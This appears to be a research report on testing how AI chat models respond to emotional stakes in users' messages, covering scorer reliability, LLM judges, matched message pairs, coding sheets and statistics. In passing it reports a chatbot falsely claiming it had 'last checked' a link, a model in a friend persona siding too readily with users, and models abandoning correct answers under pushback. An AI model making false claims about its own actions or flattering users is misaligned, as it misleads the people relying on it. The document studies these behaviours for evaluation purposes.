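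| Show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validate the person's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicate an understanding of the person's experience? | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether the helper had understood. This suggests that scorers could agree well on order, which depends on what comes first in a reply, but perhaps less well on directness.

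Across all 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the median of three experts' ratings. The higher figure doesn't show that Gemini is better than an expert, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than any one person's ratings.

Gemini did badly at judging whether the helper dismissed the person's emotions, with a kappa of only 0.17. That is a serious weakness for this kind of test, because a judge needs to catch remarks like "At least he had a long life." Dismissive replies may have been rare in the 50 conversations, which would make the figure unstable, but a tester shouldn't assume without checking that newer judges have solved the problem.

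### Why the standard is agreement and not perfection

Comparing how often a judge agrees with experts to how often the experts agree with each other shows whether the judge does worse than another expert would. The judge's agreement with a single expert doesn't show this on its own, because experts themselves disagreed fairly often about whether the helper showed understanding by paraphrasing.

Scores based on correct answers also depend heavily on the scale. When Kumar and colleagues treated the median expert rating as correct, the experts' own average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 63.9 for EPITOME and 32.0 for Perceived Empathy. Perceived Empathy has a seven-point scale and EPITOME a three-point one, so there are more ways to miss the exact answer slightly on Perceived Empathy. By weighted kappa, which penalises small differences less than large ones, the experts agreed more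 on Perceived Empathy than on EPITOME.

If experts can't agree on a question, a judge that matches them is not much use. In Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, says that LLM judges "are only as reliable as the framework is". When experts disagree, the tester should first try to make the question clearer. The experts in this study had little training in the frameworks, so they might have agreed more after practising together.

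### What crowdworkers and users add

The crowdworkers' median kappa with the experts was 0.33, and their average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. One helper replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed with the experts, while the others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding.

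On six questions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had shared their troubles. The crowdworkers came closer to these ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11, which suggests that the crowdworkers weren't simply careless. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers and the people who shared their troubles may both just have been generous. Even so, the experts' 0.11 is very low, and a tester who wants to know how a reply felt to the person who received it shouldn't rely on expert ratings.

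Every conversation in the study involved someone's troubles, so it can't show whether a judge would notice unwanted sympathy. People also wrote all the supportive replies, so the findings may not apply to replies from models, which write rather differently.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested scorers on replies by a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The model answered posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. As a friend, it agreed more often with the writer's account of events and judgement of other people. The researchers call this agreement "endorsement". The reply that sided with the grounded teenager against the parents had this fault, but endorsement can be fair when someone has treated the writer badly.

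Ninety-four non-expert American adults checked a sample of the replies for endorsement. By majority vote, they found 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They also rated the friend's replies about as helpful as the therapist's. Two LLM judges did better, with weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 against the trained raters' average. Endorsement is hard to identify even for the trained raters, who reached only 0.40 with each other.

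The adults read replies to other people's posts, so the study can't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have been better or worse at spotting endorsement. They might have been better because they knew how one-sided their account was, or worse because they wanted someone to agree.

### Choosing between two replies

Scorers can also compare two replies instead of rating one, as they do in *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares human supporters with language models. The researchers chose 280 moments in supportive conversations when someone had revealed distress or asked for help, and had both people and models write the next message. They also had a model rewrite the distressed person's lines in 20 other conversations to make that person angry, sceptical or resistant to help.

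Superficial warmth doesn't work in these adversarial conversations. Someone who has just written "Stop telling me you understand" is unlikely to welcome "I understand how hard this must be". The human supporters were more likely to acknowledge the frustration openly or set a boundary, while the models tended to keep offering reassurance and solutions.

Human judges saw pairs of replies without knowing who had written them. Their only instruction was to choose the reply that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically. LLM judges, unlike the human judges, had a rubric, which covered whether a reply sounded human, acknowledged feelings, picked up details, moved the conversation forward and stayed within its role.

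| Who agreed | Percentage of pairs |
|---|---|
| People with each other | 79.5 |
| People with LLM judges | 78.7 |
| People with LLM judges, ambiguous pairs | 61.3 |
| People with LLM judges, adversarial conversations | 76 |
| LLM judges with each other | 85.9 |

Agreement of 61.3 per cent is not impressive, since guessing between two replies would produce about 50 per cent. But the human judges had reached no clear consensus on the ambiguous pairs, so no judge could have agreed with every human judge. The adversarial figure is reassuring, although it comes from only 20 conversations.

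The LLM judges agreed more with each other than with people, so adding a second LLM judge can make a result look more certain without bringing it closer to human judgement. When the LLM judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour a warm reply that would fit any conversation. For example, a judge might prefer "I'm so sorry you're going through this difficult time" to "So sorry about Biscuit."

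The human judges had no rubric, so their choices show only what people liked. This helps a tester who wants to know which of two acceptable replies is better, but not one who wants to know whether either reply meets a particular criterion. Staff at Hippocratic AI helped create the benchmark, and the company also makes the model that ranked second on it, but this has little bearing on the agreement figures.

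### Length and stock phrases

Many scorers would probably mark down "Oh no. I'm so sorry" for being short, even when nothing more is needed. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models in spoken conversation, found a 17.3 per cent bias towards longer replies in LLM judges and a 12.9 per cent bias in people. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 people typically rated longer replies as more compassionate. Those replies may have deserved their higher ratings, since the best-rated ones also offered several kinds of support.

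LLM judges may also undervalue very short turns. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 cases in which LLM and human ratings of interview answers differed most. Ten involved brief answers such as "mm-hmm", which the LLM judge rated lower on most measures. Interview answers are not replies to someone describing a problem, but an LLM judge could easily mark down brevity in those replies too.

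High overall agreement doesn't rule out a judge's bias towards long answers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on LLM ratings, demonstrates this with simulated data. The simulated judge favours long answers but passes all the tutorial's earlier checks of reliability and agreement. The bias appears only when the researchers subtract the human score from the judge's score for each answer and find that the difference grows with length. A simpler check is to add a paragraph of padding to a good short reply and see whether its score goes up.

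Stock phrases are harder to catch because each reply can look fine by itself. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labelled what each part of a supportive reply does, such as paraphrasing the person's situation or giving advice. They found that models usually follow one pattern. After an optional expression of feeling, the reply alternates between paraphrasing and validating, then moves to advice and information, sometimes with more encouragement along the way.

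This pattern fitted 83 to 90 per cent of replies from three models, and 60 to 83 per cent from three newer ones. It fitted 40 per cent of replies by paid human writers and only 6 per cent of popular Reddit comments. Raters still found the models' replies more empathic than the paid writers' replies. A rater who reads one reply cannot tell that thousands of other users are getting much the same thing.

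Searching for repeated wording will miss most such patterns. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026, *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*) collected 16,975 messages that people wrote to simulated partners in trouble. About 97.5 per cent were unique, and "I'm sorry to hear that" appeared as a whole message only 13 times. Yet the researchers sorted the sentences into 128 recurring themes, such as naming an emotion. Testers measuring repetition should likewise label what each sentence does, then compare replies to many different messages. They should score repetition separately from how well each reply fits, or a model could lose marks for a good "I'm sorry for your loss".

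### Knowing that a machine wrote it

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when told a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing participants' feelings and caring about them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the studies with 272 people and a different model, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original.

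Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of the stated author from the effect of the text. They showed 1,454 people a medical question with an answer by either ChatGPT or a physician, and varied whom they named as the author. The table gives the average empathy ratings out of five.

| Actual author | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it | Participants believed a physician wrote it |
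|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Believing that a physician had written the answer raised its rating by about a third of a point or less, while the actual author made a difference of about one point. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also found that people still rated AI replies as more compassionate when they knew who had written them. So labelling replies as AI-written lowers their ratings, but doesn't necessarily put them below human replies.

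A tester who compares a model's replies with people's should not tell raters which are which, because knowing would affect their ratings. But people who use a chat model know that it is a machine, so blind ratings probably overstate how empathic its replies will seem to them. To find out how the replies come across in actual use, the tester needs ratings from people who know that a model wrote them.

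### A rule for choosing scorers

Who should score the replies depends on the criterion. If a scorer can assess it from the text, two trained coders should independently score the same sample of replies. If they agree well with each other, and an LLM judge agrees with them about as well, the judge can score the rest. If the coders disagree, the tester should reword the criterion before using an LLM judge. If the criterion concerns what the user wanted or felt, the tester should ask users.

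The coders can be trained undergraduates. Ruben and colleagues trained eleven to rate 13 features of the medical answers, without telling them who had written the answers or what the study was for, and the students' agreement was excellent. A quick briefing may not be enough, though, since the crowdworkers who rated the EPITOME conversations had up to an hour of training and still fell short of the experts.

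Even categories that seem simple need testing. Coders developing the scheme for *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* reached a kappa of 0.78 for sympathy but only 0.50 for advice and 0.39 for encouragement. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' 2025 study agreed much more about advice, so the definition probably matters as much as the category.

| What the tester wants to know | Who should score it |
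|---|---|
| Does the reply acknowledge the loss? | An LLM judge, after trained coders have checked a sample |
| Does sympathy or practical help come first? | An LLM judge, after the same check |
| Is the sympathy too direct, or not direct enough? | Trained coders, unless a judge matches them on this question |
| Does the reply minimise the loss or add a bright side? | Trained coders, with a judge only to flag possible cases |
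| Does it take the user's side too readily? | Trained coders or a checked LLM judge, but not crowdworkers alone |
| Does a change of subject leave the trouble behind too soon? | Trained coders who read the whole conversation |
| Did the user want sympathy, and did it help? | The user |

The LLM judge should not come from the same family as the model it is scoring. Chi and colleagues and *HEART* both took this precaution. The judge should also see the plain half of each matched pair, the message without emotional stakes. If it has seen only messages about a dog's death, it may give full marks to a reply that offers condolences to someone who has found cheaper dog food.

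## Building a test from conversational findings

Even excellent scorers can't make up for badly chosen messages. Before running the test, a tester therefore has to decide which situations to cover, where the messages will come from, how to pair them, how long the conversations will last, and how to code and report the replies.

### Choosing the situations

The tester first decides which kinds of emotional stakes to cover and where the user will mention them. One workable plan uses six kinds: a death, an illness, a failure, a fright, a quarrel and a piece of good news. The user can mention each as the reason for the request, in an unrelated remark before it, in an unrelated remark after it, or in an earlier message in the same chat. With five pairs of messages for each combination of kind and position, the test has 120 pairs. The son's calls about compassion fares are a good model for stakes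 mentioned as the reason for the request, since he needed a ticket because his mother was ill.

Some messages don't fit this plan. "Mum died this morning" makes no request, so no plain version can make the same request. A weak hint such as "surviving" can have a plain version, but a model shouldn't lose marks for not responding to the hint. The tester can put these messages in separate sets and report the results for each.

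A tester may learn more from messages about a failed driving test or a cancelled holiday than from messages about bereavements and disasters. Nobody will dispute that bereavements and disasters matter, but most models will probably notice the stakes in a message like "My baby died".

The tester should also write down which finding each situation rests on. Schegloff (2009), in *One perspective on Comparative Perspectives*, tells researchers who take a finding from one setting to another to say exactly what the practice is, ask whether the same features are likely to hold in the new setting, describe how the settings differ, and say what there is to gain. For the criterion of order, the tester's note might read, "Friends who are telling a trouble tend to resist advice they haven't asked for. In a chat, this means suggestions about the trouble itself. A friend can interrupt the advice, but a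 user gets it all at once." If the tester can't write such a note, the situation may rest only on the tester's own idea of good manners.

### Collecting or writing the messages

In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) applied conversation analysis to WildChat-1M, a large public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The thesis examines how users respond when a chatbot tells them something they can see is wrong. Erdal searched for users' statements that something had gone wrong and, separately, for chatbots that apologised turn after turn. Erdal identified 24 conversations in which the user treated an error as a problem over several turns, and closely analysed excerpts from six of them.

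The thesis takes its title from a user who wanted a link to a laptop's support page and kept getting the wrong one. Erdal points out that the user treats ChatGPT both as a failed tool ("a robot") and as someone to complain to ("mister"). Few people would think to include "mister" in a test message they invented.

The 24 conversations don't show how common such exchanges are, because the searches could only find ones with recognisable wording. This would be a bigger problem for a tester looking for emotional stakes, since a search for "died", "funeral" or "heartbroken" would miss the message about Biscuit. Reading a random sample of messages takes much longer, but it turns up stakes that nobody would think to search for. It also supplies plenty of ordinary requests to use as plain messages.

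Logs raise privacy problems even when users have agreed to share their chats, because users can't consent for the mother, boss or neighbour they wrote about. Removing names may not be enough. Lesley's acquaintance was the buyer for the only horsehair factory left in England, and anyone in that trade would know who he was. A tester who sends a logged message to a company's model also gives its details to the company. It is safer to keep only the structure of a message, such as a death mentioned in six words after a request, and invent the details.

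Recordings from conversation analysis have a different advantage, because they show how another person responded and what the teller did next. Some collections, such as the Santa Barbara Corpus of Spoken American English, are openly available. Others may require registration, ethics training, a stated research purpose or a fee. Holmes and colleagues combined 180 conversations from established collections with 293 from other researchers and TalkBank, an online repository.

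A transcript, with its overlaps and half-finished words, is a very odd message to paste into a chat box. Transcripts of some of the best-known recordings have been in print for decades, so a model's training data may include the calls between Emma and Lottie. People who agreed to let researchers study their phone calls did not necessarily agree to have their words sent to an AI company, so the tester needs to check the terms of each collection.

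Messages that testers write themselves are the cheapest and raise the fewest privacy problems, provided they don't draw on the private lives of people the testers know. To keep emotion from dominating a message, a tester can first draft a plain question about cancelling an order, then mention a death as briefly as a customer would.

A sensible compromise is to use recordings to decide what a good reply does, logs to learn how people phrase things, and newly written messages for the test itself.

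### Making matched pairs

A better way to make the plain half of a pair is to replace the sentence about the stakes with a neutral reason for the request, of similar length. Deleting the sentence is quicker, but it also shortens the message and removes the reason for the request, and the model might react to either change.

| Request | With stakes | Without stakes |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I cancel a repeat order of dog food?" | "We had to put Biscuit down on Tuesday." | "We found a cheaper brand on Tuesday." |
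| "Can you write to my manager and say I can't work on Friday?" | "My brother's been taken into hospital." | "My brother's flying in from Lisbon." |
| "How much does it cost to change a front door lock?" | "We got burgled last night." | "We get the keys on Saturday." |
| "Can you make this email to my landlord shorter?" | "I got the job in Leeds!" | "I've copied in the agent!" |

Both messages to the landlord have an exclamation mark. If only one had it, a model might reply cheerfully to that one because of the punctuation.

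A tester can accidentally write stakes into the plain half. For example, "We can't afford the good stuff any more" explains a cancelled order as well as "We found a cheaper brand" does, but it may be a sign of money trouble. The tester can show each message to a few people who don't know what the test is for and ask what, if anything, they can infer about the writer's circumstances. If several of them mention a worry in the plain half, that half needs rewriting.

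The two halves contain the same request, but the best help may differ slightly. Someone who has just been burgled might want to know whether their insurer will pay for the lock. The tester should note such differences in advance, or coders may treat useful advice as a departure from the plain reply.

Some of the plain halves should contain words that often go with bad news, as in "My phone died on Tuesday" or "This spreadsheet is killing me". A model that offers condolences for the phone is reacting to a word rather than to what has happened. If none of the plain halves contain such words, a model could get a low false-alarm rate just by reacting to words like "died".

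### Running the conversations

The tester should send each message in a pair in a new chat, with the same instructions and settings, and repeat this several times. Ten runs of the message about Biscuit give a better estimate of how the model handles that message, but they are still only one test item. Counting them as ten items would make the results look far more certain than they are.

A tester needs more than one reply to see whether a model follows a change of subject or drops its sympathy when the user does. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) studied repair, or how people sort out misunderstandings, in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*. Their method shows how a tester can turn a finding about several turns into a test. They gave five models 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that didn't, then continued each conversation in three versions.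 The user asked "Are you sure?" in the first, whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct in the second, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" in the third. They chose 36 because it was a plausible size but wasn't the answer to any of the problems.

This produced 76,665 final replies. On the problems that had an answer, GPT-4o kept more than 99 per cent of its right answers when the user questioned them, but it also kept more than 70 per cent of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected between 62 and 70 per cent of its wrong answers, depending on the follow-up, but gave up between 31 and 43 per cent of its right ones. If the researchers had questioned only wrong answers, the DeepSeek model would have looked much better than GPT-4o at accepting correction, and they would have missed that it was also much too ready to back down when it was right. Plain messages in a test of emotional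 stakes similarly show whether a model responds to stakes that aren't there.

Lachenmaier and colleagues also checked whether models that answered an impossible problem at least mentioned that something was wrong with it. Two people coded 100 replies. When they disagreed, they looked again and recorded no mention unless one of them had missed an obvious cue. The same rule would suit uptake, since a user is unlikely to notice an acknowledgement that trained coders have to search for.

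The researchers told the models to put their final answer in a box so that a computer could mark it. This part of the study is less suitable for copying because it may have encouraged the models to give an answer even when there wasn't one. Similarly, a tester who adds "Reply in one sentence" to make coding easier is no longer testing how the model normally replies.

A test of emotional stakes can use fixed follow-ups too. After the first reply about Biscuit, the tester could continue the chat in three versions:

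- "Thanks. Can I get a refund on the last bag?" The model should answer the question and leave the dog alone.
- "He was fourteen. The house is very quiet." The model should respond to this.
- "It's fine, I just need the steps." The model should give the steps and drop the sympathy.

The question about the refund also works in the plain half, where the second follow-up could become "He's fourteen. He'll eat anything." The third follow-up makes sense only if the model has offered sympathy without giving the steps, so the tester needs a rule about when to send it. Without that rule, the user will sometimes ask for steps that are already on the screen, and the model's reply won't be worth coding.

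A complaint such as "Did you not see what I said about my dog?" is a poor follow-up because almost any model would probably apologise, whether or not it had noticed Biscuit's death. When the user with the laptop complained, ChatGPT apologised and suggested that the link had changed since it "last checked", though it had never checked. Erdal argues that chatbots mirror how users hold them to account, and produce what looks like an explanation when a user treats them as owing one.

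### Coding the replies

Before running the test, the tester fills in a card for each message. The card records what the user is asking for, whether a reply must, may or should not acknowledge any stakes, the minimum and maximum directness of that acknowledgement, what should come first in the reply, and two or more acceptable replies. Coders then use the following sheet for every reply.

| Criterion | Question for the coder | Possible answers |
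|---|---|---|
| Request | Does the reply do what the user asked? | Yes, partly, no, nothing asked |
| Uptake | Which words treat the message as having emotional stakes? | The words themselves, "none" or "unclear" |
| Directness | Is the acknowledgement within the limits on the card? | Too little, within the limits, too much |
| Order | Does the part that should come first do so? | Yes, no, either order will do |
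| Condolence | Does the reply introduce a bright side, religious belief, comparison or cause of death before the user does? | No, yes (say which), no death |
| Topic shift | Who changed the subject? Had the model acknowledged the trouble by then? Is the new subject connected? | User or model, then yes or no to each, or no change |

The questions are separate so that a reply can pass on one criterion and fail on another. In *Negotiating shared understanding*, Healey, Hough and colleagues (2025) review two decades of schemes for coding repair and warn that mutually exclusive categories cause trouble with ambiguous cases. They also found a remark's purpose harder to code than its form, because purpose depends more on context. The sheet therefore asks coders to copy out the words that show uptake, so that two coders who disagree can see whether they were looking at different words or judging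 the same words differently.

Coders will still need rules for borderline cases. *Coding Social Interaction* (Clayman and Heritage, 2025) treats deciding what counts as a case as a separate phase between developing the categories and testing them. For example, "Sorry to see you go! Here's how to cancel" contains an apology, but for losing a customer, so it shouldn't count as uptake. "Sorry about Biscuit, and enjoy the spare cupboard space!" shows uptake but also adds a bright side, so coders should record both.

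Coders have to read the message as well as the reply, because "That's wonderful" suits the job in Leeds but not the hospital. This makes it harder for coders to agree. *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, which coded therapists' words in relation to the client's previous turn, describes the same difficulty, but its researchers valued the freedom to interpret the situation from the participants' point of view. Coders and LLM judges should see replies to both messages in each pair, in random order.

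The tester can check the sheet before using it on a model. Healey and colleagues describe an early scheme for coding repair, made up of yes-or-no questions. Its developers tried it on 76 examples that conversation analysts had already published, and its classifications matched the published ones 75 per cent of the time. A tester could try the sheet on the conversations in earlier sections in much the same way. If Jenny's response to Katharine's "very bad" test score gets good marks, the sheet needs more work.

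### The case against counting

Many conversation analysts would object to building such a test. In *Analyzing Single Episodes of Interaction*, Schegloff (1987) recalls an early study of how phone calls begin. One rule described 499 of the 500 calls, which most social scientists would consider a triumph. But the two people in the remaining call had also managed to start a conversation, and Schegloff wanted to know how. He found a different account that covered all 500 calls and explained why the original rule usually worked. He would not have found it if he had dismissed the remaining call as an exception.

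In Schegloff's view, people create order in each conversation as it happens, so analysts must be able to explain single cases. Labelling a case doesn't explain it, and Schegloff calls this "a taxonomic act, not an analytic one" in a passage Macbeth quotes in *CA and its heresies*.

In a note on their study, Holmes and colleagues give a more practical reason for not counting how often advisers say "just". Speakers restart, correct and abandon what they are saying, which makes it hard to count neatly. The researchers also wanted to show that people can use "just" in this way, and a single clear case shows that, however rarely people do it.

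Stivers (2015), in *Coding social interaction*, accepts that coding can reduce complicated behaviour to simple categories, but argues that it can still follow the principles of conversation analysis if the categories come from close study of real conversations. Macbeth quotes two advantages that Stivers sees in coding. Researchers can use it to answer questions that conversation analysis can't answer alone, such as whether a practice varies with age or culture, and it can bring the research to people who would not otherwise read it.

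Macbeth is unconvinced and asks whether those are questions for conversation analysis at all. One of Macbeth's examples is a study in which researchers classed listeners' blinks as long if they lasted at least 410 milliseconds. People in a conversation don't measure one another's blinks, so Macbeth doubts that the distinction means anything to them. Stivers and Rossi favour coding, but in *Finding codability* (2025) they share part of this concern, saying that codes are valuable only if they reflect what matters to the people in the conversation.

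According to Healey and colleagues, Schegloff judged coding by whether its benefits justify what it loses, and they think the benefits do. Choosing and analysing four examples of repair took them about twelve hours, while coding the same four with a simple scheme took less than one hour, including instruction. Counting can also reveal connections that no single case could. They cite a study of psychiatric consultations in which patients were more likely to keep to their treatment when there was more clarification of what the psychiatrist was saying.

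Macbeth's objection is weaker against a model test than against research into conversation. A company choosing between two models wants to know which one ignores losses more often, and a single case can't answer that, however well someone analyses it. Evaluators are the kind of outsiders whose questions Macbeth doesn't want conversation analysis to take on, but they still need an answer.

The objections do affect how a tester should count. A cut-off such as "an acknowledgement must have at least five words" is as arbitrary as one of 410 milliseconds, because "Oh no" can be enough. Schegloff (1993), in *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation*, discusses the numerator, the denominator and where the data come from. In a hit rate, the denominator is the number of messages that call for an acknowledgement, so the choice of messages matters too. If the tester includes one from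 someone who was widowed in 2009 and is filling in a form, a model that tactfully doesn't mention the death will be marked as having missed it.

A tester should also read the exceptions. If a model acknowledges the death in its replies to 119 of 120 messages and recommends a puppy formula in the other, its hit rate is excellent, but that reply is the one most worth investigating. Perhaps the message said "We lost Biscuit" and the model took this to mean that the dog had run away.

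### Reporting the results

Suppose a tester runs 120 matched pairs on two models. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges stakes in the 120 messages that have them | 96 | 118 |
| Acknowledges stakes in the 120 messages that don't | 30 | 90 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.55 | 0.23 |

A test without plain messages would produce only the hit rates, and Model B would come first because it misses only two of the 120 losses, frights and promotions. But it also responds with sympathy or delight to three quarters of the messages where nothing has happened. The difference between the two rates shows how well a model distinguishes emotional messages from plain ones, and Model A is well ahead on this measure.

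The two rates should be reported along with the difference between them. The difference is zero both for a model that offers condolences to everybody and for one that never acknowledges anything. Those models need opposite corrections, and a developer who saw only the difference wouldn't know which to make.

The tester also needs to know how much the results might change with a different set of pairs. Estimating this requires each model's results on both halves of each pair, which the totals don't show.

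| Where the model acknowledges stakes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the half that has them | 72 | 29 |
| In both halves | 24 | 89 |
| Only in the plain half | 6 | 1 |
| In neither half | 18 | 1 |

Each pair in the first row scores 1, each pair in the third row scores −1, and the rest score 0. Model A's average is (72 − 6) ÷ 120, or 0.55, the same as the difference between its rates. The standard error estimates how much that average would vary from one set of pairs to another. To calculate it, the tester takes the average of the squared scores (78 ÷ 120 = 0.65), subtracts the square of the average score (0.55² = 0.3025), divides the result by the number of pairs and takes the square root. This gives about 0.054.

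A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, which gives 0.44 to 0.66 for Model A and 0.15 to 0.31 for Model B. To compare the models, the tester should subtract Model B's score from Model A's for each pair and calculate an interval for the average difference. The table doesn't show how the models' scores are related across pairs, but if they were unrelated, the interval for Model A's lead of 0.32 would be 0.18 to 0.45. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to the tester's particular choice of pairs.

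This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester had written 12 pairs and reworded each one ten times, the interval would be much too narrow. Results for each kind of stakes are also less certain than the overall result, because dividing the pairs among six kinds leaves only 20 for each. A hit rate of 0.80 on 20 messages has an interval from about 0.58 to 0.92, so a claim on that evidence that a model is better with illness than with quarrels may well be wrong.

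When a model acknowledges stakes in both halves of a pair, the copied words can help show why. If Model B writes "I'm sorry to hear that" both to the person whose dog has died and to the person buying cheaper dog food, it is probably using a stock opening. If it writes "So sorry about Biscuit" to one and "Sorry the old brand got so expensive" to the other, it is responding to the details of each message but offering sympathy too readily.

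False alarms may also matter more in use than they appear to in the table, because most messages have no stakes. Suppose one message in twenty has them. Out of 1,000 messages, Model A would acknowledge 40 of the 50 with stakes and about 238 of the 950 without. Model B would acknowledge 49 and about 713. There would probably be fewer false alarms in real use, because the tester wrote the plain halves to resemble messages with stakes, and a request to sort a spreadsheet is harder to misread. But a company whose customers mostly send such requests might reasonably give the false-alarm rate more weight than the hit rate.

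Neither rate shows whether the user got any help. For example, a user writes, "My brother's been taken into hospital. Can you write to my manager and say I can't work on Friday?" Model A replies, "I'm sorry, I hope he's all right. Here's a message you can send," and writes it. Model B replies, "I'm so sorry about your brother. That must be frightening. Do you know what's wrong with him?" Both replies count as hits, but Model B hasn't written the message and has given the user a question to answer.

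The tester should therefore also count the replies that both acknowledge the stakes and do what the user asked. If Model A does both in 90 of the 120 messages with stakes and Model B does both in 78, the rates are 0.75 and 0.65, and Model B no longer leads even on the messages that suited it best. Comparing these messages with their plain halves can help explain why. If Model B writes to the manager when the brother is flying in from Lisbon but not when he is in hospital, its sympathy is getting in the way of the task. If it writes in neither case, the problem is unrelated to the brother's situation.

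## Checking whether the criteria hold for written chat with a machine

The findings behind the five criteria come mostly from spoken conversations between people. A chat user types, hears no tone of voice, and is dealing with a system that a company built to be helpful. The way two sisters talk on the phone may therefore be a poor guide to what the user expects.

The criteria may partly fit written chat, since Meredith (2014) found that friends chatting on Facebook drew on what they knew of both spoken and written conversation. But the differences between the two matter more for some criteria than for others.

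### Typing instead of talking

A typed "oh no" has no tone of voice, so it may fall below the minimum level of directness. *Managing the Therapeutic Relationship in Online Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression* (Ekberg, Barnes and colleagues, 2013) examines 22 pairs of therapists and clients who worked by instant messaging. After a client answered a question, the therapists sometimes commiserated, treating the answer as bad news, and sometimes thanked the client, treating it as information.

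One client, Amanda, described her four children, including a son recovering from a heroin habit. The therapist replied, "Thankyou for all that info," and asked whether the children were all from the same marriage. The therapist had asked for the information, and Amanda had also called her son lovely company. So although the reply looks cold on the page, a coder who expected sympathy after every mention of heroin would probably have been too strict.

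A model also can't murmur while the user is typing. Danby, Butler and Emmison (2009), in *When 'listeners can't talk'*, compared phone and web counselling at an Australian helpline for young people. On the phone, counsellors said "Mm hm" to show they knew the caller hadn't finished. In both media, they could paraphrase what the client had said. So evidence that a tiny response is enough in the middle of a story is weak support for a tiny reply in chat, where the model answers only after the user presses send.

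Users sometimes press send before they have finished, though. *Analysing Technological Affordances of Online Interactions Using Conversation Analysis*, which draws on 75 Facebook chats and recordings of the participants' screens, reports that people sometimes split what they had to say across several messages. Biscuit's owner might send "We had to put Biscuit down on Tuesday" and then start typing the question about the order. A model that answers the first message with three paragraphs interrupts the owner, so a tester should include some split messages.

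The Facebook chats also weaken the criterion of order. Joe tells Isla that someone tried to add photos of him, but she is already typing about needing to cook. Three other messages appear before she asks "who". Neither seems bothered, because Joe's message is still on the screen. In speech, a delay that long might well have seemed like no answer. A chat user can see the whole reply at once, so a kind sentence below the cancellation steps isn't lost. Testers therefore have more reason to fail a reply for leaving something out than for putting it second.

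Changing the subject also works differently in written chat. On the phone, two people move away from a trouble together, step by step, and either can stop the change at any point. A model can go from the dog to the refund to a discount code in one reply, before the user can object. The findings about gradual changes are therefore of little use in deciding how to arrange a single reply, but it still makes sense to check who changed the subject and whether the model had acknowledged the trouble.

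Writing may strengthen the case for uptake of emotional cues. Meredith and Stokoe (2014) showed that people in Facebook chats correct messages before sending them, and that only the writer sees these corrections. Someone who types "haha" after mentioning a failed driving test, or says that their dog died, could have deleted those words before sending. They chose to let the reader see them, though perhaps to explain a request rather than to get sympathy.

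The condolence criterion probably suffers least from the move to writing, because people have long sent condolences in cards and letters.

Talking to a machine rather than a person mainly changes how people respond to advice. Friends resist advice partly because taking it means admitting that the adviser knows better. Users presumably lose little standing by taking advice from a program they opened for help. But a SENSE-7 participant also objected to early advice from a model, so loss of standing isn't the only reason people object.

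### Patients who answer a machine

Recordings can show whether people treat a machine as a listener at all. Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent*, analysed calls by Dora, a voice assistant that phones patients after cataract surgery to check on their recovery. They compared how people answered its opening question in earlier and later versions.

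In the earlier calls, Dora typically asked, "how are you feeling today." One patient waited 1.4 seconds before saying "good". Others said "i'm okay" or "feeling better", with a flat or falling pitch. Hazel and colleagues take this as a sign that the patients were treating Dora as a device for recording information.

In the later calls, people said more. One answered "okay. apart from dry eyes?" and another "not too bad at all. thank you?" One asked Dora how it was. Their answers mostly ended on a rising pitch, which can invite the other speaker to continue. Hazel and colleagues suggest that these people heard a friendly enquiry and answered more as they would answer a person, which makes it possible for them to experience the call as empathetic.

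One proposal is to judge a machine's empathy by what people do during the conversation as well as by what they report afterwards. On this view, what matters is whether patients treat the turns of the machine, Dora, as caring, regardless of whether it feels anything.

The proposal avoids one problem with ratings, which is that someone who believes no machine has genuine empathy can rate a chatbot's empathy without thinking about the conversation. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) asked people who had discussed a news article with a person or a chatbot whether their partner "had genuine empathy". The chatbots scored lower than the human partners, but people rated the chatbot conversations as better.

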